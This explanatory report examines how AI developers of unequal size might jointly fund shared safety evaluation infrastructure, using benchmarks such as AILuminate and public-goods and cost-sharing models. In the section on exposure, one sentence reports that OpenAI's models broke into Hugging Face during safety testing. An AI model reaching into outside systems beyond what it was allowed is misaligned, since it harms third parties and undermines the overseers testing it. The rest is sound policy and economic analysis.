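# Voluntary funding of shared safety evaluation infrastructure among AI developers of unequal size

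## Shared evaluation tools and the companies that might pay for them

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone do serious harm, or does harmful things on its own. The companies that train AI models (developers) run these tests themselves and also let outside specialists run them. Both need questions to put to the model, software that records and scores the replies, a secure place for dangerous tasks, and people who can read the results. Most of this evaluation infrastructure could serve many developers at once, but nobody has to pay for the shared part. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In the United States, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary commitment at the White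 House on September 29, 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Some sharing already happens. Several large developers fund the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. The British government gives away Inspect, a program for running tests, and a nonprofit called METR examines leading developers' models. But developers differ greatly in money, technical skill and what they stand to lose, so it is worth asking whether companies this unequal keep paying for something they could share, and what keeps them paying.

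### One test, from question set to grade

AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard test with a fixed scoring method) from the nonprofit association MLCommons, shows the parts of an evaluation clearly. It measures how a chatbot responds when a user asks for something dangerous or illegal. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the work began with a written standard that defines 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and specifies which answers count as violations. Three hired suppliers then wrote most of the 24,000 prompts. Half form a practice set and half an official set, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright, and others imitate a user who knows enough to add a cover story, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

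A program called ModelBench sends the official prompts to the chatbot and collects its answers. A panel of other language models, some of which MLCommons tuned on answers that human raters had labelled, then marks each answer as violating or not. The score *S* is the percentage of violating answers, and the grade depends mostly on how that score compares with a reference:

*S\** = *S*(chatbot) / *S*(reference)

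MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models (those anyone can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. It then grades a chatbot by the ratio of its score to the reference. A ratio of 0.5 or less gets "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", and 3 or more "Poor". For example, a chatbot that gives 120 violating answers to the 12,000 official prompts scores 1%. If the reference score is 1.5%, the ratio is 0.67 and the published grade is "Good". "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of 0.1%, or 12 violations.

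A good grade is limited evidence of safety. The test covers single questions rather than long conversations, and the judging models often mark safe answers as unsafe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against prompts designed to break its defences. Developers therefore need harder tests as well. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated attack on a corporate network in which the model must work through 32 steps as a hacker would.

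The next developer can reuse the hazard standard, prompts, software, judging models and simulated network. However much the industry shares, each developer still has to test its own model, pay for the computing and fix any problems that turn up.

### Which parts can shut out a non-payer

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude non-payers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, applies this scheme to AI. Public goods and club goods can both be shared without being used up, but only the supplier of a club good can exclude non-payers. A private good is depleted by use, and its supplier can exclude non-payers.

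| Part of the infrastructure | Can its owner shut out non-payers? | Does use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open software, published benchmarks | No | No | Public |
| Hidden test sets | Yes | No, unless the questions leak | Club |
| Secure test environments | Yes | Only when computing capacity runs short | Club |
| Evaluators' working time | Yes | Yes | Private |

Developers can free ride on the public goods in the first row, using what others paid for while contributing less than their own benefit would justify. A developer that downloads free testing software costs its makers almost nothing. Free riding becomes a problem if every developer does it, because software needs maintenance and published test questions become less useful over time. Blomquist and colleagues likewise expect too little investment, because a company pays the whole cost of a safety measure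 but gets only part of the benefit. They argue from theory and from comparisons with climate and public health, not from measurements of what AI companies pay.

AILuminate belongs partly in each of the first two rows. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts, supplies the rest on request and keeps the official set secret, because a developer that had seen the official prompts could train its model to pass the test. Secrecy also lets MLCommons withhold access to the test. It can permanently ban a developer's system for breaking the rules, and companies that sponsored the first release had the option of being included in its results.

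When the test questions and the model are both secret, either the evaluator normally has to give the developer the questions or the developer has to give the evaluator the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind avoided this. The questions were run on a Gemini model inside a sealed computing environment on Google's cloud, so Google could not read the questions and the evaluator could not see the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part. An environment like this could serve many developers, and its operator could charge each of them to use it.

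Evaluators' time cannot be shared the way tools can, because a biologist who spends a week on one company's model cannot spend that week on another's. Developers also limit this time by deciding how long outsiders get with a model. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the model Astra and received four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. Someone has to train and pay more evaluators, because admitting more developers does not add to the time available.

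If better testing prevents a catastrophe, it protects everyone, including companies that never paid for it, and no supplier can exclude them from that benefit. A club that charges for its test set still cannot charge for the lower risk, and turning away developers who will not pay may raise the risk for its own members.

### What building and running a test costs

Sharing a test saves money when it is expensive to build and cheap to reuse. If a test costs *F* to build and *c* for each company to run, *n* companies that each build their own version spend *n*(*F* + *c*) in total. If they build one version and share it, they spend *F* + *nc*. This saves (*n* − 1)*F*, and the saving grows by *F* with each company that joins.

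The cost of building evaluations varies widely. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding assistants carry out harmful requests, cost $1,224 in calls to AI models for 150 finished items, or about $8 each, excluding the researchers' pay. The evaluation company EquiStamp considered a far more expensive cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that he would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

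Ten flaws at the lower price would cost $500,000. Five developers buying separate sets would spend $2.5 million in total, but they could share one set for $100,000 each if they trusted one another to keep it secret. One leading developer didn't see the need, telling Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws.

Running costs have risen as tests moved from questions and answers to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, but a single attempt can still be cheap. In its cyber tests, AISI paid around $10 per run on average and always less than $60, with a cap of 50 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites an AISI paper in which the best attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the simulated corporate network, with 100 million tokens, cost about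 $80 and took around ten hours.

The cost of an evaluation grows with the number of tasks and repetitions. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of a software-repair benchmark at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model in its comparison. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives about $9,500 for one evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers. Running nine models across nine agent benchmarks cost about $40,000, with each combination run once. A single run is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on one try may succeed on all of eight tries only 25% of the time. Running each combination eight times would cost roughly $320,000. These larger figures come from tests of ability, not danger, so they are only a guide to the cost of a demanding safety test of an agent.

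The simple case for sharing is weaker when a test costs more to run than to build, because splitting the cost of building it leaves most of the bill unchanged. Running costs are also hard to reduce for agent benchmarks. According to the same article, researchers can cut the computing for question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking of models, but the best reductions for agent benchmarks are by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Joint funding helps most with tests that are expensive to build, such as those that need rare software flaws, expert-written questions or secure environments.

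Companies and researchers could also share results. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model because none of them can see the others' detailed records. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive run twice would save more than all compression techniques combined. The article gives no calculation, and it promotes a particular format for sharing records.

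A company can pay for a test without building it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four arrangements: a government institute builds the test, the institute builds it jointly with contractors, an independent group builds it on a grant, or the developer builds it. They propose nine criteria for choosing, including cost, expertise, access to the model and conflict of interest, and use them first to identify who is able to build the test, then who among those is fast and independent enough. They assign a test of detailed bioweapon instructions, which may draw on classified information, to government. For many cyber tests they recommend grants to independent groups, perhaps with a duty on developers to build some tests as well. The memo is based on worked examples and does not include data on how any of these arrangements performed. Its main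 warning, which applies directly to voluntary funding, is that a developer has reason to build tests that make its own model look good, and that an outside group that depends on developers' money may have the same incentive.

### Three kinds of size

The most obvious inequality among developers is money, which is hard to measure. Listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta publish audited accounts, but for privately held developers the public figure usually comes from a company statement or press report. It is often a "run rate", which multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve and can be far higher than the past year's revenue. In an invented example, an equal share of $100,000 in the cybersecurity test would be 0.001% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year and 2% for one that takes in $5 million. The larger company could easily pay for the whole test alone. Blomquist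 and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, but a very rich developer may be in the same position.

A company's technical skill is only loosely related to its wealth. Free software is of little use without engineers who can run it and interpret the output, so a small developer may be unable to benefit even from a public good. But a company with little cash and one excellent security team can contribute work that others would struggle to buy. AILuminate lists staff of NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Intel and the smaller developer Cohere among its many authors, alongside academics and nonprofits. Google could also supply a secure environment for the double-blind trial from its own cloud business, whereas most developers would have to rent one.

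Developers also differ in their exposure, meaning the harm a company's model could do and what lawsuits and a damaged reputation would then cost the company. A rich developer with many users could lose a great deal in court. A small one could lose everything it has, but no court can collect more than that, so other people would bear part of the damage from a serious accident. Exposure also depends on how a company releases its model. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that when users can download and retrain a model, evaluators need equally deep access to test it for misuse. A small company that gives its model away may therefore need more demanding tests than a larger one that keeps its model on its own servers. Exposure can also change suddenly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing, Axios reported. By the end of September,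 both OpenAI and Anthropic had said that they were expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents.

A company's place on one of these scales doesn't reliably predict its place on the others. Cisco is a very large network equipment company but a minor developer of AI models, and it built its own security benchmark because it found nothing suitable to measure them with. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers separately in six domains, including current harms, safety frameworks and governance. NVIDIA, perhaps the oddest case, has ample money and skill, and the AILuminate paper's first-named author works there. Yet MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a page of results for the French-language test, lists an NVIDIA model among those whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave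 their results out.

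## Theory: who pays when contributors differ in size

Economists have a standard model of people with unequal budgets who each decide how much to pay toward something they all use. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, gave it its best-known form, and it carries over to companies without much change. Each company has a budget *w*, which it splits between its own use, *x*, and a gift, *g*, to the shared good:

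*x* + *g* = *w*

Each company values *x* and the total of all gifts, *G*, and does not care who paid for *G*. The companies choose once, at the same time, so the model leaves out the threats and promises that become possible when they contribute year after year.

The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of gifts in which no company could do better by changing only its own gift. There is only one such set if a richer company would want more of both *x* and *G*. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, proves this with diagrams for two contributors.

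### Three budgets and one gift

Suppose that every company's satisfaction *U* follows the formula

*U* = *x*^0.9 · *G*^0.1

A company with these tastes that expected no help would keep 90% of its budget and give 10%. If others give something, it treats their gifts as an addition to its own resources and wants *G* to be a tenth of the sum. Its own gift is therefore

*g* = 0.1*w* − 0.9 × (the others' gifts)

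or nothing, if that figure is negative.

Suppose three developers have budgets of 100, 20 and 5, and each wants total funding, *G*, to be a tenth of the sum of its own budget and what the others give. The largest gives 10. The middle one then wants *G* to be 3 (a tenth of 20 + 10), and the smallest wants it to be 1.5 (a tenth of 5 + 10). *G* is already 10, so neither gives anything.

If the three companies instead had equal budgets of 41.7, each would give about 1.5 and the total would drop to about 4.5. Both totals are below the efficient total, where the companies' combined willingness to pay for one more unit of *G* equals its cost of 1. With this formula, a company will pay *x*/(9*G*) for one more unit. Adding this up across the three companies and setting the sum equal to the cost gives (125 − *G*)/(9*G*) = 1, so the efficient total is 12.5 in both cases.

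| Budgets | Gifts | Total *G* | Share of the efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 20, 5 | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 80% |
| 41.7 each | about 1.5 each | about 4.5 | 36% |

Inequality raises provision here because each company ignores the benefit to the others, and that benefit is smaller when budgets are unequal. A company stops giving when another unit is worth 1 to itself, which is what the unit costs. With equal budgets, all three companies reach that point, so another unit would be worth 3 to them together. With unequal budgets, another unit is worth 1 to the large company but only 0.22 and 0.06 to the other two. The large company pays and gets most of the benefit, so its private decision is fairly close to the efficient one.

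Even a fairly large company can give nothing. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, derive the minimum budget at which a company starts to contribute. In this example it is nine times *G*, or 90, so a company with a budget of 80 would leave the company with 100 to pay for everything. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the fraction of people who give shrinks toward zero as the economy grows. He took this as a reason to doubt the model, since the result contradicts even the broadest facts about charity.

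### Transfers that change nothing

In the model, moving money between contributors can leave total funding unchanged, a result economists call neutrality. The case above has only one contributor, so this example uses budgets of 49, 46 and 30. The gifts are 4, 1 and 0, and *G* is 5. If 0.5 moves from the second company to the first, the first raises its gift to 4.5 and the second cuts its gift to 0.5. *G* is still 5, and both companies still keep 45 for themselves.

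Ley notes that neutrality holds only if no contributor loses more than it was giving. In this example, the second company can lose at most 1. If it loses 6, it stops giving, the first company pays alone from a budget of 55, and *G* rises to 5.5. Neutrality also fails if the money comes from a company that wasn't contributing. Moving 1.9 from the third company to the first raises *G* to 5.1, because the third company was giving nothing and so could not give less.

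Small companies can sometimes gain by giving money to the large one so that it buys more for everybody. Faias and colleagues show that non-contributors who all transfer money to a contributor can end up better off, but only under favourable conditions. In the case with budgets of 100, 20 and 5, the large company would put only a tenth of whatever it received into *G*, and the middle company values a unit of *G* at 0.22. More than 45 companies of that middle size would have to pay together before each of them gained, and none would pay without an agreement that bound the rest.

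By the same arithmetic, public funding displaces company gifts. Suppose a government taxes the company with a budget of 100 by 5 and spends the money on *G*. The company cuts its gift from 10 to 5, and the total doesn't change. If a foundation contributes 5 of its own money instead, the company cuts its gift to 5.5, and *G* rises by only 0.5. On this account, a government institute that gives away testing software mostly saves money for the developers who would otherwise have paid.

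There are good reasons to doubt that companies behave quite like this:

- A company may value its own gift as well as the total. Faias and colleagues describe Andreoni's later work on this "warm glow". For a developer the equivalent might be good publicity or influence over how a benchmark defines a violation. Outside money then replaces less of its gift, because nobody else's money buys the same advantage.
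- Companies may face different costs. A developer with an excellent security team can produce a cybersecurity test for less than a developer that has to hire one, so moving money between them changes how much testing it buys.
- Transfers can change prices. If money moves toward companies that hire more biologists, evaluators' wages may rise for everyone.

Neutrality can hold even with more than one shared good. Suppose one company funds only a benchmark, another funds only a secure test environment, and a third funds both. If money moves from the first company to the second, the third can restore both totals by shifting some of its contributions from the test environment to the benchmark. Faias and colleagues report a proof that this works whenever contributors remain linked in this way.

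The model also implies that all contributors with the same tastes end up with the same amount for their own use, however unequal they were at the start, which is hard to believe of AI developers. It also doesn't easily explain why Cohere's staff worked on AILuminate alongside staff from Google and Meta, unless Cohere gained something from taking part that it could not have gained by waiting. The model is more useful for showing the direction of incentives than for predicting actual contributions. Laboratory experiments on human subjects, covered in a later section, test it more directly.

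### Olson's thesis and the meaning of "large"

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that small members of a group tend to exploit large ones, because once the member that gains most has bought some of a shared good for itself, the others have little reason to add more. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied the idea to military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), arguing that large members of NATO would carry more than their proportional share of the cost of defence.

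The contribution model gives the same result, and the burden can be very lopsided. In the first example, the large company has 80% of the money and pays 100% of the bill. With budgets of 49 and 46, the richer company gives four times as much as the other, though its budget is only about 7% larger. Olson also thought that large groups would do worse than small ones at supplying a shared good. In the contribution model, supply depends instead on how the group's money is divided, so a group of fifty developers that includes one very large one may supply more than a group of three equal developers.

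A contributor can be "large" without being rich. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, each participant compares the value *v* it gets from a working computer system with the cost *c* of a unit of effort, and budgets play no part. When reliability depends on the total effort, the participant with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* does all the work and the others do none. For a developer, *v* depends heavily on exposure to safety failures and *c* on technical skill, so the company that pays could be one with modest revenue and a great deal to lose.

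The developer that builds a test may also not be the one that can build it at the lowest cost. Suppose developer A values a test at 10 and can build it at a cost of 2 per unit, while developer B values it at 3 and can build it at a cost of 1. A has the higher ratio of value to cost, 5 against 3, so A builds the test at twice what it would cost B. Both could gain if A paid B to build it, but that requires a contract and will not happen through voluntary gifts alone.

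Developers also need skill to benefit from shared tools. *Wealth inequality and collective action* (Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov, 2007) studies shared goods that are worth more to people who own something to use with them, as irrigation is worth more to a farmer with more land. Likewise, a small developer that lacks the engineers to run testing software may give nothing because it would get little in return, not because it is free-riding. Helping it use the software would do more for safety than asking it for money.

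The order of moves also affects who pays. Varian shows that a participant who commits first can sometimes leave someone else to pay for everything, and that this never raises total effort in the additive case. With budgets of 49, 46 and 30, the first company would do better by irrevocably committing to give nothing. The second would then give 4.6, and the total would fall from 5 to 4.6. The company with a budget of 100 wouldn't gain by doing this to rivals with 20 and 5, because they would supply only 2 between them. A standoff over who should pay is therefore a bigger danger among developers of similar size than in an industry with one clear leader.

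### Adding up, best effort and weakest effort

So far every unit of effort has counted equally, whoever supplied it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares this rule with the best-shot rule, under which only the largest single effort counts, and the weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest does. Evaluation infrastructure has examples of all three.

A bank of test questions is close to the sum of what developers contribute. If one developer contributes 1,000 prompts about cyberattacks and another adds 500 about poisons, everybody can use 1,500, minus any duplicates. Software for running tests depends more on the best effort, because all developers can adopt the best program and a second, inferior one adds little. The secrecy of a hidden test set depends on the weakest effort. If five developers hold copies of the questions and one leaks them through careless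 storage, the other four cannot make the questions secret again.

Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worse under the best-shot rule than under the sum, and milder under the weakest-link rule. For example, the three equal companies with budgets of 41.7 give about 4.5 in total when their gifts add up. When only the largest gift counts, one company gives about 4.2 and the other two give nothing. The efficient amount is 12.5 in both cases. The model also does not determine which company should pay under the best-shot rule, so two might build the same tool or all three might wait. This problem disappears if one company is much richer than the others, because it would build the tool whatever they did.

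Under the weakest-link rule, inequality does the opposite. This invented example uses Varian's set-up. Effort costs 1 per unit, and the chance of success is 1 − e^(−effort), so each extra unit helps less than the one before. A company that values success at *v* and acts only for itself would stop adding effort when its chance of success reached 1 − 1/*v*. Three companies that value success at 10, 5 and 2 would choose 90%, 80% and 50%. The table compares them with three companies that each value it at 5.67, which gives the same sum.

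| How efforts combine | Success with values of 10, 5 and 2 | Success with equal values | Best for the three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 90% | 82% | 94% |
| Weakest effort | 50% | 82% | 82% |

When the benefit depends on the sum of contributions, the company with the most at stake pays alone and gets fairly close to the joint optimum. When it depends on the weakest effort, the company with the least at stake sets the level, because the other two gain nothing from guarding their copies more carefully than it does. Equal companies would reach the joint optimum in this second case without help, which is why Hirshleifer could be fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods, but AI developers are far from equal.

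The 50% success rate is only the best of many possible outcomes. If each company expects the others to be careless, it has no reason to be careful, so a success rate close to zero can also persist. Varian points out that a legal standard of due care gives participants a level of care to settle on. A written security standard for everyone who holds the questions might do the same without a law, but it would not by itself make the least exposed company care more, so large companies may have to pay for that company's security.

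Varian shows that adding participants tends to improve results when efforts add up and worsen them when the weakest effort determines the outcome, because a larger group is more likely to include both a very strong participant and a very weak one. Each new member of a club with a hidden test set may bring money for new questions but also creates another place from which the questions could leak. The sealed environment in Google DeepMind's double-blind trial avoids this trade-off because secrecy no longer depends on the most careless developer. How well the environment is built depends on the strongest effort.

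Few real cases fit these extremes exactly. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) examines the "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods that lie between them, such as dikes and atmospheric monitoring. For example, if each developer receives only a fifth of a hidden test set, a leak ruins that fifth but the rest remains useful.

### When the other users are competitors

In all these models a company is at worst indifferent to what others get from its gift. AI developers compete for customers, so a tool that helps a rival may cost the giver some sales. Suppose that a large developer spends 1 on a shared test. The test is worth 1.3 to the developer itself and 0.5 to each of two rivals. Without rivalry the developer gains 0.3 and pays willingly. If every unit of benefit to its rivals costs it 0.4, its net return is

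1.3 − 1 − 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.1

and it stops paying. The break-even point is a loss of 0.3 per unit. If the developer can keep the test to itself, it is back to a gain of 0.3, so rivalry favours private tests over shared ones.

Rivalry can also remove the companies' common interest in sharing. Suppose the other two developers also lose 0.4 for every unit that a competitor gains. Each of them gets 0.5 from the test and loses 0.72 because the other two benefit, so the gift leaves all three worse off. A better agreement on who pays would not help, because they have no joint gain to divide. The gains go to customers and the public. A competitor's gain could also help a developer. If an accident at one developer made customers distrust all of them, helping a rival test its model would protect the giver's own sales.

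Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which such effects arise from competition. An upstream provider sells access to a language model, and several downstream firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, build competing products on it. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains over a fee with each firm separately. The firms then choose their own safety investments and finally how much to produce. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the firms money, and safety investment makes accidents rarer.

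In this model, a firm's profit rises when its competitors' costs rise, and it rises more when their products are close substitutes. With three similar firms, Tsoy's profit formula implies that a firm loses γ/(2 + γ) for each unit that a rival gains directly from lower costs, where γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. That loss is at most a third, which is less than the 0.4 in the example above. But it reaches the break-even value of 0.3 when γ is about 0.86, and a developer whose product was that easy to replace would have reason to stop giving.

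The downstream firms treat the provider's investment as a substitute for their own. If the provider invests *n* and a firm adds *k*, the firm's effective level of safety investment is

*k* + *n*^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general safety data suits each firm's product less well than the firm's own data. Each firm has a target level, and it adds just enough to reach that target. Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider invests 2,500, which is worth 50 to each firm, every firm adds 50. If the provider invests 4,900, every firm adds 30 and the level is still 100. Only when the provider's investment is worth more than 100 does safety improve, and by then the firms have stopped investing. This resembles the crowding out in the contribution model, except that the provider's spending saves money for all the firms at once.

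Those savings are a reason to invest upstream, but the provider may still invest too little, because it has to recover its costs through fees and captures only part of what the firms gain. Tsoy's formulas imply, for example, that with subscription fees, equal bargaining power and ρ = 0.5, the provider invests about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the firms are still investing too. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't when each bargains separately. Developers that negotiated individually with a shared evaluation body could face the same problem.

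Competition has a different effect on firms' spending on their own safety. Tsoy finds that downstream firms generally invest more in their own safety than would maximise industry profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its competitors. Together with the rivalry example, this suggests that developers could spend heavily on their own testing and still refuse to pay for shared infrastructure. Low contributions to a joint fund are therefore weak evidence that a company neglects safety.

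Tsoy's assumptions limit how far the model applies to AI developers. The main version has one provider, and only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, though an extension that makes the provider liable gives similar results. The firms are alike, so the model cannot show which of several unequal companies would pay. Tsoy also assumes that access to the language model does not let one firm drive the others out of the market, and the analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

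*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models catastrophes directly. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which raises their chance of winning a race, and safety. In the main version, each developer may cause a disaster that harms all of them, so the chance of avoiding disaster is the product of the individual chances. If two developers each have a 99% chance of avoiding one and a third has an 80% chance, the combined chance is only 78%, so the least careful developer has a large effect on the shared risk here too.

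Jensen and colleagues then make computing cheaper for one developer. A small discount can reduce safety when better performance makes a system harder to keep safe. A large enough discount raises safety as close to certainty as one likes, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can be careful without falling behind. This fits the contribution model's finding that a dominant company supplies more than equals do, but it also suggests that a modest lead may be worse than none. However, the model treats computing as the only input and doesn't let developers enter or leave the race. Each developer's safety spending also makes only its own system safer, so a dominant developer could be very careful and still contribute nothing that others could use.

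## Theory: fee rules and repeated contributions

Software needs maintenance and test questions become less useful over time, so companies that share evaluation infrastructure must repeatedly decide whether to pay for it. Each company can therefore threaten to stop paying next year if the others don't pay this year, and this threat can sustain contributions that no company would make in a single round. But the threat is weak against a company much larger than its partners.

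### A large company with a small partner

Suppose two companies have 10 between them every year. Each 1 that either contributes produces 1.6 of benefit, split equally. The contributor gets back only 0.8, so contributing loses money in any single year, although the two companies together gain 0.6. Suppose also that once either holds back, neither contributes again. *A reversed form of public goods game* (2022) calls players who behave like this "Grim" and cites a general result that full cooperation can last among them, provided a condition holds for every player.

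That condition depends on *d*, the weight from 0 to 1 that a company puts on next year relative to this year. It combines patience with the chance that the arrangement survives. A company that values next year's money at 90% of this year's, and sees a 70% chance that the arrangement will survive, has a *d* of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

If each company has 5 and contributes all of it, each receives 8 a year. A company that keeps its 5 gets 9 this year (its own 5 plus 4 from its partner's contribution) and 5 in every later year. It gains 1 now and loses 3 a year from then on, and those losses are worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*) today. They outweigh the gain if *d* is at least 0.25. The same steps give a rule for any pair of contributions:

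*d* ≥ own contribution / (4 × partner's contribution)

The 4 is 0.8 divided by 0.2, because a company gains 0.8 from each unit its partner gives and loses 0.2 on each unit it gives.

| Endowments | Contributions | *d* the richer company needs | *d* the poorer company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | none below 1 | 0.06 |
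| 8 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

With endowments of 8 and 2, the richer company gets 8 from full cooperation, the same as it would have if neither company contributed. It can gain an extra 1.6 by withholding its contribution this year, and it loses nothing when cooperation then ends, so full cooperation cannot be sustained however patient the company is.

Cooperation becomes possible again if the richer company gives only 4 of its 8. It then ends each year with 8.8 instead of 8. Holding back would gain it 0.8 once and cost it 0.8 in every later year, so it keeps contributing if *d* is at least 0.5. It still gives twice as much as its partner, though this is only half of what it has and the partner gives everything. However, total contributions fall from 10 to 6. Taking the same percentage from both companies would not help, however low the percentage, because the richer company would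 still give four times as much as its partner and get back only what it gave.

In the one-time model of the previous section, the richest company paid alone and inequality raised the total. The first units were worth more to that company than they cost, so it bought them whatever the others did. Here, no unit is worth its cost to the giver, so a company contributes only to keep its partner contributing, and a small partner has little to withhold. Both situations can apply to the same developer. With budgets of 100, 20 and 5, the large company bought 10 units for its own benefit, and it would need something in return only for the further 2.5 units needed to reach the efficient total.

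*Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* reports that differences between players can help in one-time games, but extreme inequality prevents cooperation in repeated ones. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues likewise start from the premise that reciprocity needs partners who are "sufficiently equal".

Some inequality in resources can help sustain cooperation if the companies also differ in skill. Suppose that each unit company A contributes produces 1.8 units of benefit and each unit from company B produces 1.4. If both have 5 units, full contribution requires a *d* of 0.33, because B loses 0.3 on every unit it gives. If A has 6 and B has 4, the requirement falls to about 0.22. If A has 4 and B has 6, it rises to 0.5. *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (2025) also finds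 that unequal endowments can make cooperation easier when productivity differs. Cooperation with a rich developer is therefore easier to sustain if that developer also has strong engineers.

Companies' relative sizes may also change. *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) models a group whose members pay part of their income into a pool and divide it equally, with nothing added. The richest member always pays in more than it takes out, and it would stop if it were sure to stay richest. It keeps paying because it may be poor later, so the pool works as insurance. Under a norm where the rich pay a smaller percentage of their income than the poor, greater inequality makes cooperation easier. Where the rich pay a larger percentage, greater inequality can make cooperation easier or harder.

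The prospect of changing places would also matter in the two-company example. If the companies with 8 and 2 had an even chance of swapping positions each year, full contribution would hold for *d* of about 0.35 or higher. Two leading developers might be in this situation, but a start-up has little prospect of changing places with Google.

### Threats that companies can believe

A threat to suspend contributions temporarily is easier to believe than a threat to end cooperation forever over one missed payment, because after a permanent end both companies would do better to start again. With 5 and 5, a one-year suspension is enough if *d* is at least 0.33. With 7 and 3, it is never enough, because the richer company gains 1.4 by holding back and loses only 1 in the year of suspension. A two-year suspension works only if *d* is at least 0.78. Unequal companies therefore need longer suspensions,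 which they may be less willing to carry out.

A threat also can't be carried out until somebody notices the breach. If noticing takes an extra year, the required *d* rises from 0.25 to 0.5 for equal companies and from 0.58 to 0.76 for the pair with 7 and 3. Cash contributions are easy to check, but a company that contributes staff time can send its weaker engineers or neglect a project. Quarterly reports on who contributed what would help and would cost little.

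Contributing nothing remains an equilibrium even when companies are patient and records are good, because neither company has a reason to contribute if it expects the other not to. Repetition makes cooperation possible without making it likely, so the companies still need some way to coordinate on it.

Imitation could lower contributions. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) studies populations in which everyone contributes, but in different amounts. The smaller contributor in effect acts as a defector toward the larger one. If one company gives 4 and another gives 2, and companies copy whichever rival does best, contributions could drift toward 2 unless everyone accepts a reason for the difference.

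### Dividing the bill

An agreed fee rule can supply that reason. Suppose that a small, a medium-sized and a large company need tests that cost 2, 5 and 12 to build. These are their stand-alone costs, meaning what each would pay for its testing without the others. Each test includes the cheaper ones, so the test that costs 12 can serve all three companies. Building separately would cost 19 in total, so sharing saves 7. A company whose fee is higher than its stand-alone cost has no financial reason to stay.

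| Company | Revenue | Stand-alone cost | Equal shares | Share by revenue | Shapley rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Middle | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| Large | 100 | 12 | 4 | 9.60 | 9.17 |

Equal shares fail immediately. The small company would pay 4 for something it could build for 2, so it leaves. The bill is still 12, so the remaining two now owe 6 each. That is more than the middle company's stand-alone cost of 5, so it leaves too, and the large company pays for everything.

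The Shapley rule splits the cost of each layer equally among the companies that need it. All three companies need the first layer, which costs 2, so each pays 0.67. The middle and large companies split the cost of the second layer, which is 3, and pay 1.5 each. Only the large company needs the last layer, so it pays the full 7.

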